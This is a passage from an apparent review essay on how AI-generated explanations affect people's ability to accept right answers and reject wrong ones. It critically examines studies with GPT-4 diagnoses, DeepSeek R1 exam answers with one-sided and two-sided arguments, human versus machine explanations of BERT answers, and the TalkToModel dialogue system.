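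The step-by-step format helped partly because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. When the researchers kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. But leaving out the other patients also removed cases in which the format might have mattered, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups it helped.

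People may still benefit from seeing the alternatives discussed when the right answer is among them. One of the options on an LSAT question is always right, but the correct diagnosis was missing from GPT-4's list for four of the 20 patients, which may help explain the list's poor result. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians can mistake five named diseases for a complete set and stop considering others. A classifier with a fixed set of categories has the same problem when an input belongs to none of them.

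In this study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses, so changing the format of the explanation could also change the diagnosis. A separate classifier chooses its label before anyone explains it, so the part of the benefit that came from better diagnoses would disappear.

The wording of a rationale can also matter. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study of 68 people checking facts, cues about the language model's certainty increased both people's trust and their confidence in their decisions.

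### Arguments for and against

An explanation written to justify one answer will be one-sided. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether presenting both sides helps. They showed 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants would mostly be unable to solve, so that they would have to depend on the explanation.

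One group saw only the answers. The others saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments from the question and the answer alone.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
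| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times higher for people who saw only the argument for it, a significant difference. People who saw both arguments also made significantly more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer.

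Palod and colleagues go further and say that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people without an explanation. Those who read the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who read both sides. With 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

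The arguments against an answer were not necessarily evidence of a mistake. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3's argument against the answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or integrate incorrectly, which is true of almost any calculation. Such warnings may help mainly by making people more cautious, which is useful when half of the answers are wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate model, showing only the argument for the answer would lead to more correct judgements than showing both sides once the model was right more than about 64% of the time. Two-sided texts would still be preferable where accepting a mistake is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

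V3 had no access to R1's reasoning, like a writer who sees only a classifier's input and label. The comparison between one-sided and two-sided arguments should therefore carry over to separate classifiers better than the results for R1's own reasoning, although exam problems are not classification tasks. Participants could not distinguish the two kinds of evidence. They said that V3's one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning.

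### Explanations made by people

Better writing might also make explanations more useful. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) used human explanations to test this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in words or by highlighting the text. In 60 of the 82 written explanations, people simply quoted or paraphrased the passage.

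Another 136 people then judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Depending on their group, they saw human highlights, highlights from one of two attribution methods, human text, text by ChatGPT, or a simpler control. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. For the machine explanations, the answers came from BERT, an older language model. ChatGPT received the passage, the question and BERT's answer, but no information about how BERT had found it, and was asked to explain why the answer was correct.

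Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well they judged the answers. The group shown Integrated Gradients highlights gave the lowest helpfulness and trust ratings but had the highest performance score. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally did better.

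Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of AI errors, because an explanation that people find helpful can lower their performance when it supports a wrong answer. The correlation is weak evidence that satisfaction caused people's mistakes. People who noticed that half of the AI's answers were wrong had good reason to trust it less, so noticing the errors may have lowered their satisfaction instead. Distrust also worked unusually well in this experiment because the AI was wrong so often.

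People could hardly have learned how BERT worked from the human highlights, which marked what a person considered good evidence and overlapped with the machine highlights by only about 21%. The human highlights did make the answers easier to check, which, according to Fok and Weld, should have helped. But participants could see the whole passage, which was only about 150 words long, so an explanation could not save them much work. Similarly, Palod and colleagues found that among participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those without an explanation judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, more than any group that had one.

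ChatGPT was explaining another model's answers in this study, so it is closer to the case of a separate classifier than the studies by Cohen and Spitzer and their colleagues. But the task was to find an answer in a text, which readers can check far more easily than a diagnosis.

### Asking follow-up questions

Unlike a fixed text, a dialogue system can respond to a reader's doubts. TalkToModel (Slack et al., 2023) lets users type questions about a separate classifier, such as how its prediction would change if a patient were younger. The system translates the question into an operation, runs it on the classifier and reports the result in words. In user tests, 73% of health workers agreed that they would use it over existing tools for understanding a disease classifier, and 85% of machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures show that people like the system,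 but they don't measure whether it helps them reject a wrong prediction.

An answer to a "what if" question has an advantage over a generated reason because it describes what the classifier actually does with a new input. A similar system for images could remove the stripes from the zebra photograph and show which of the two classifiers depended on them.

Some evidence suggests that conversation improves decisions. In two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table, people could question a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. However, the model was discussing its own answers and could bring up facts for the person to check. A classifier's response to an altered patient record shows how the classifier behaves but doesn't verify the real patient's diagnosis.

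Fok and Weld also warn that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases. Someone who already believes a prediction may ask only questions whose answers support it. A dialogue system could counter this by suggesting a test that might prove the user wrong, but the preference ratings for TalkToModel can't show whether people would welcome such suggestions or learn from them.
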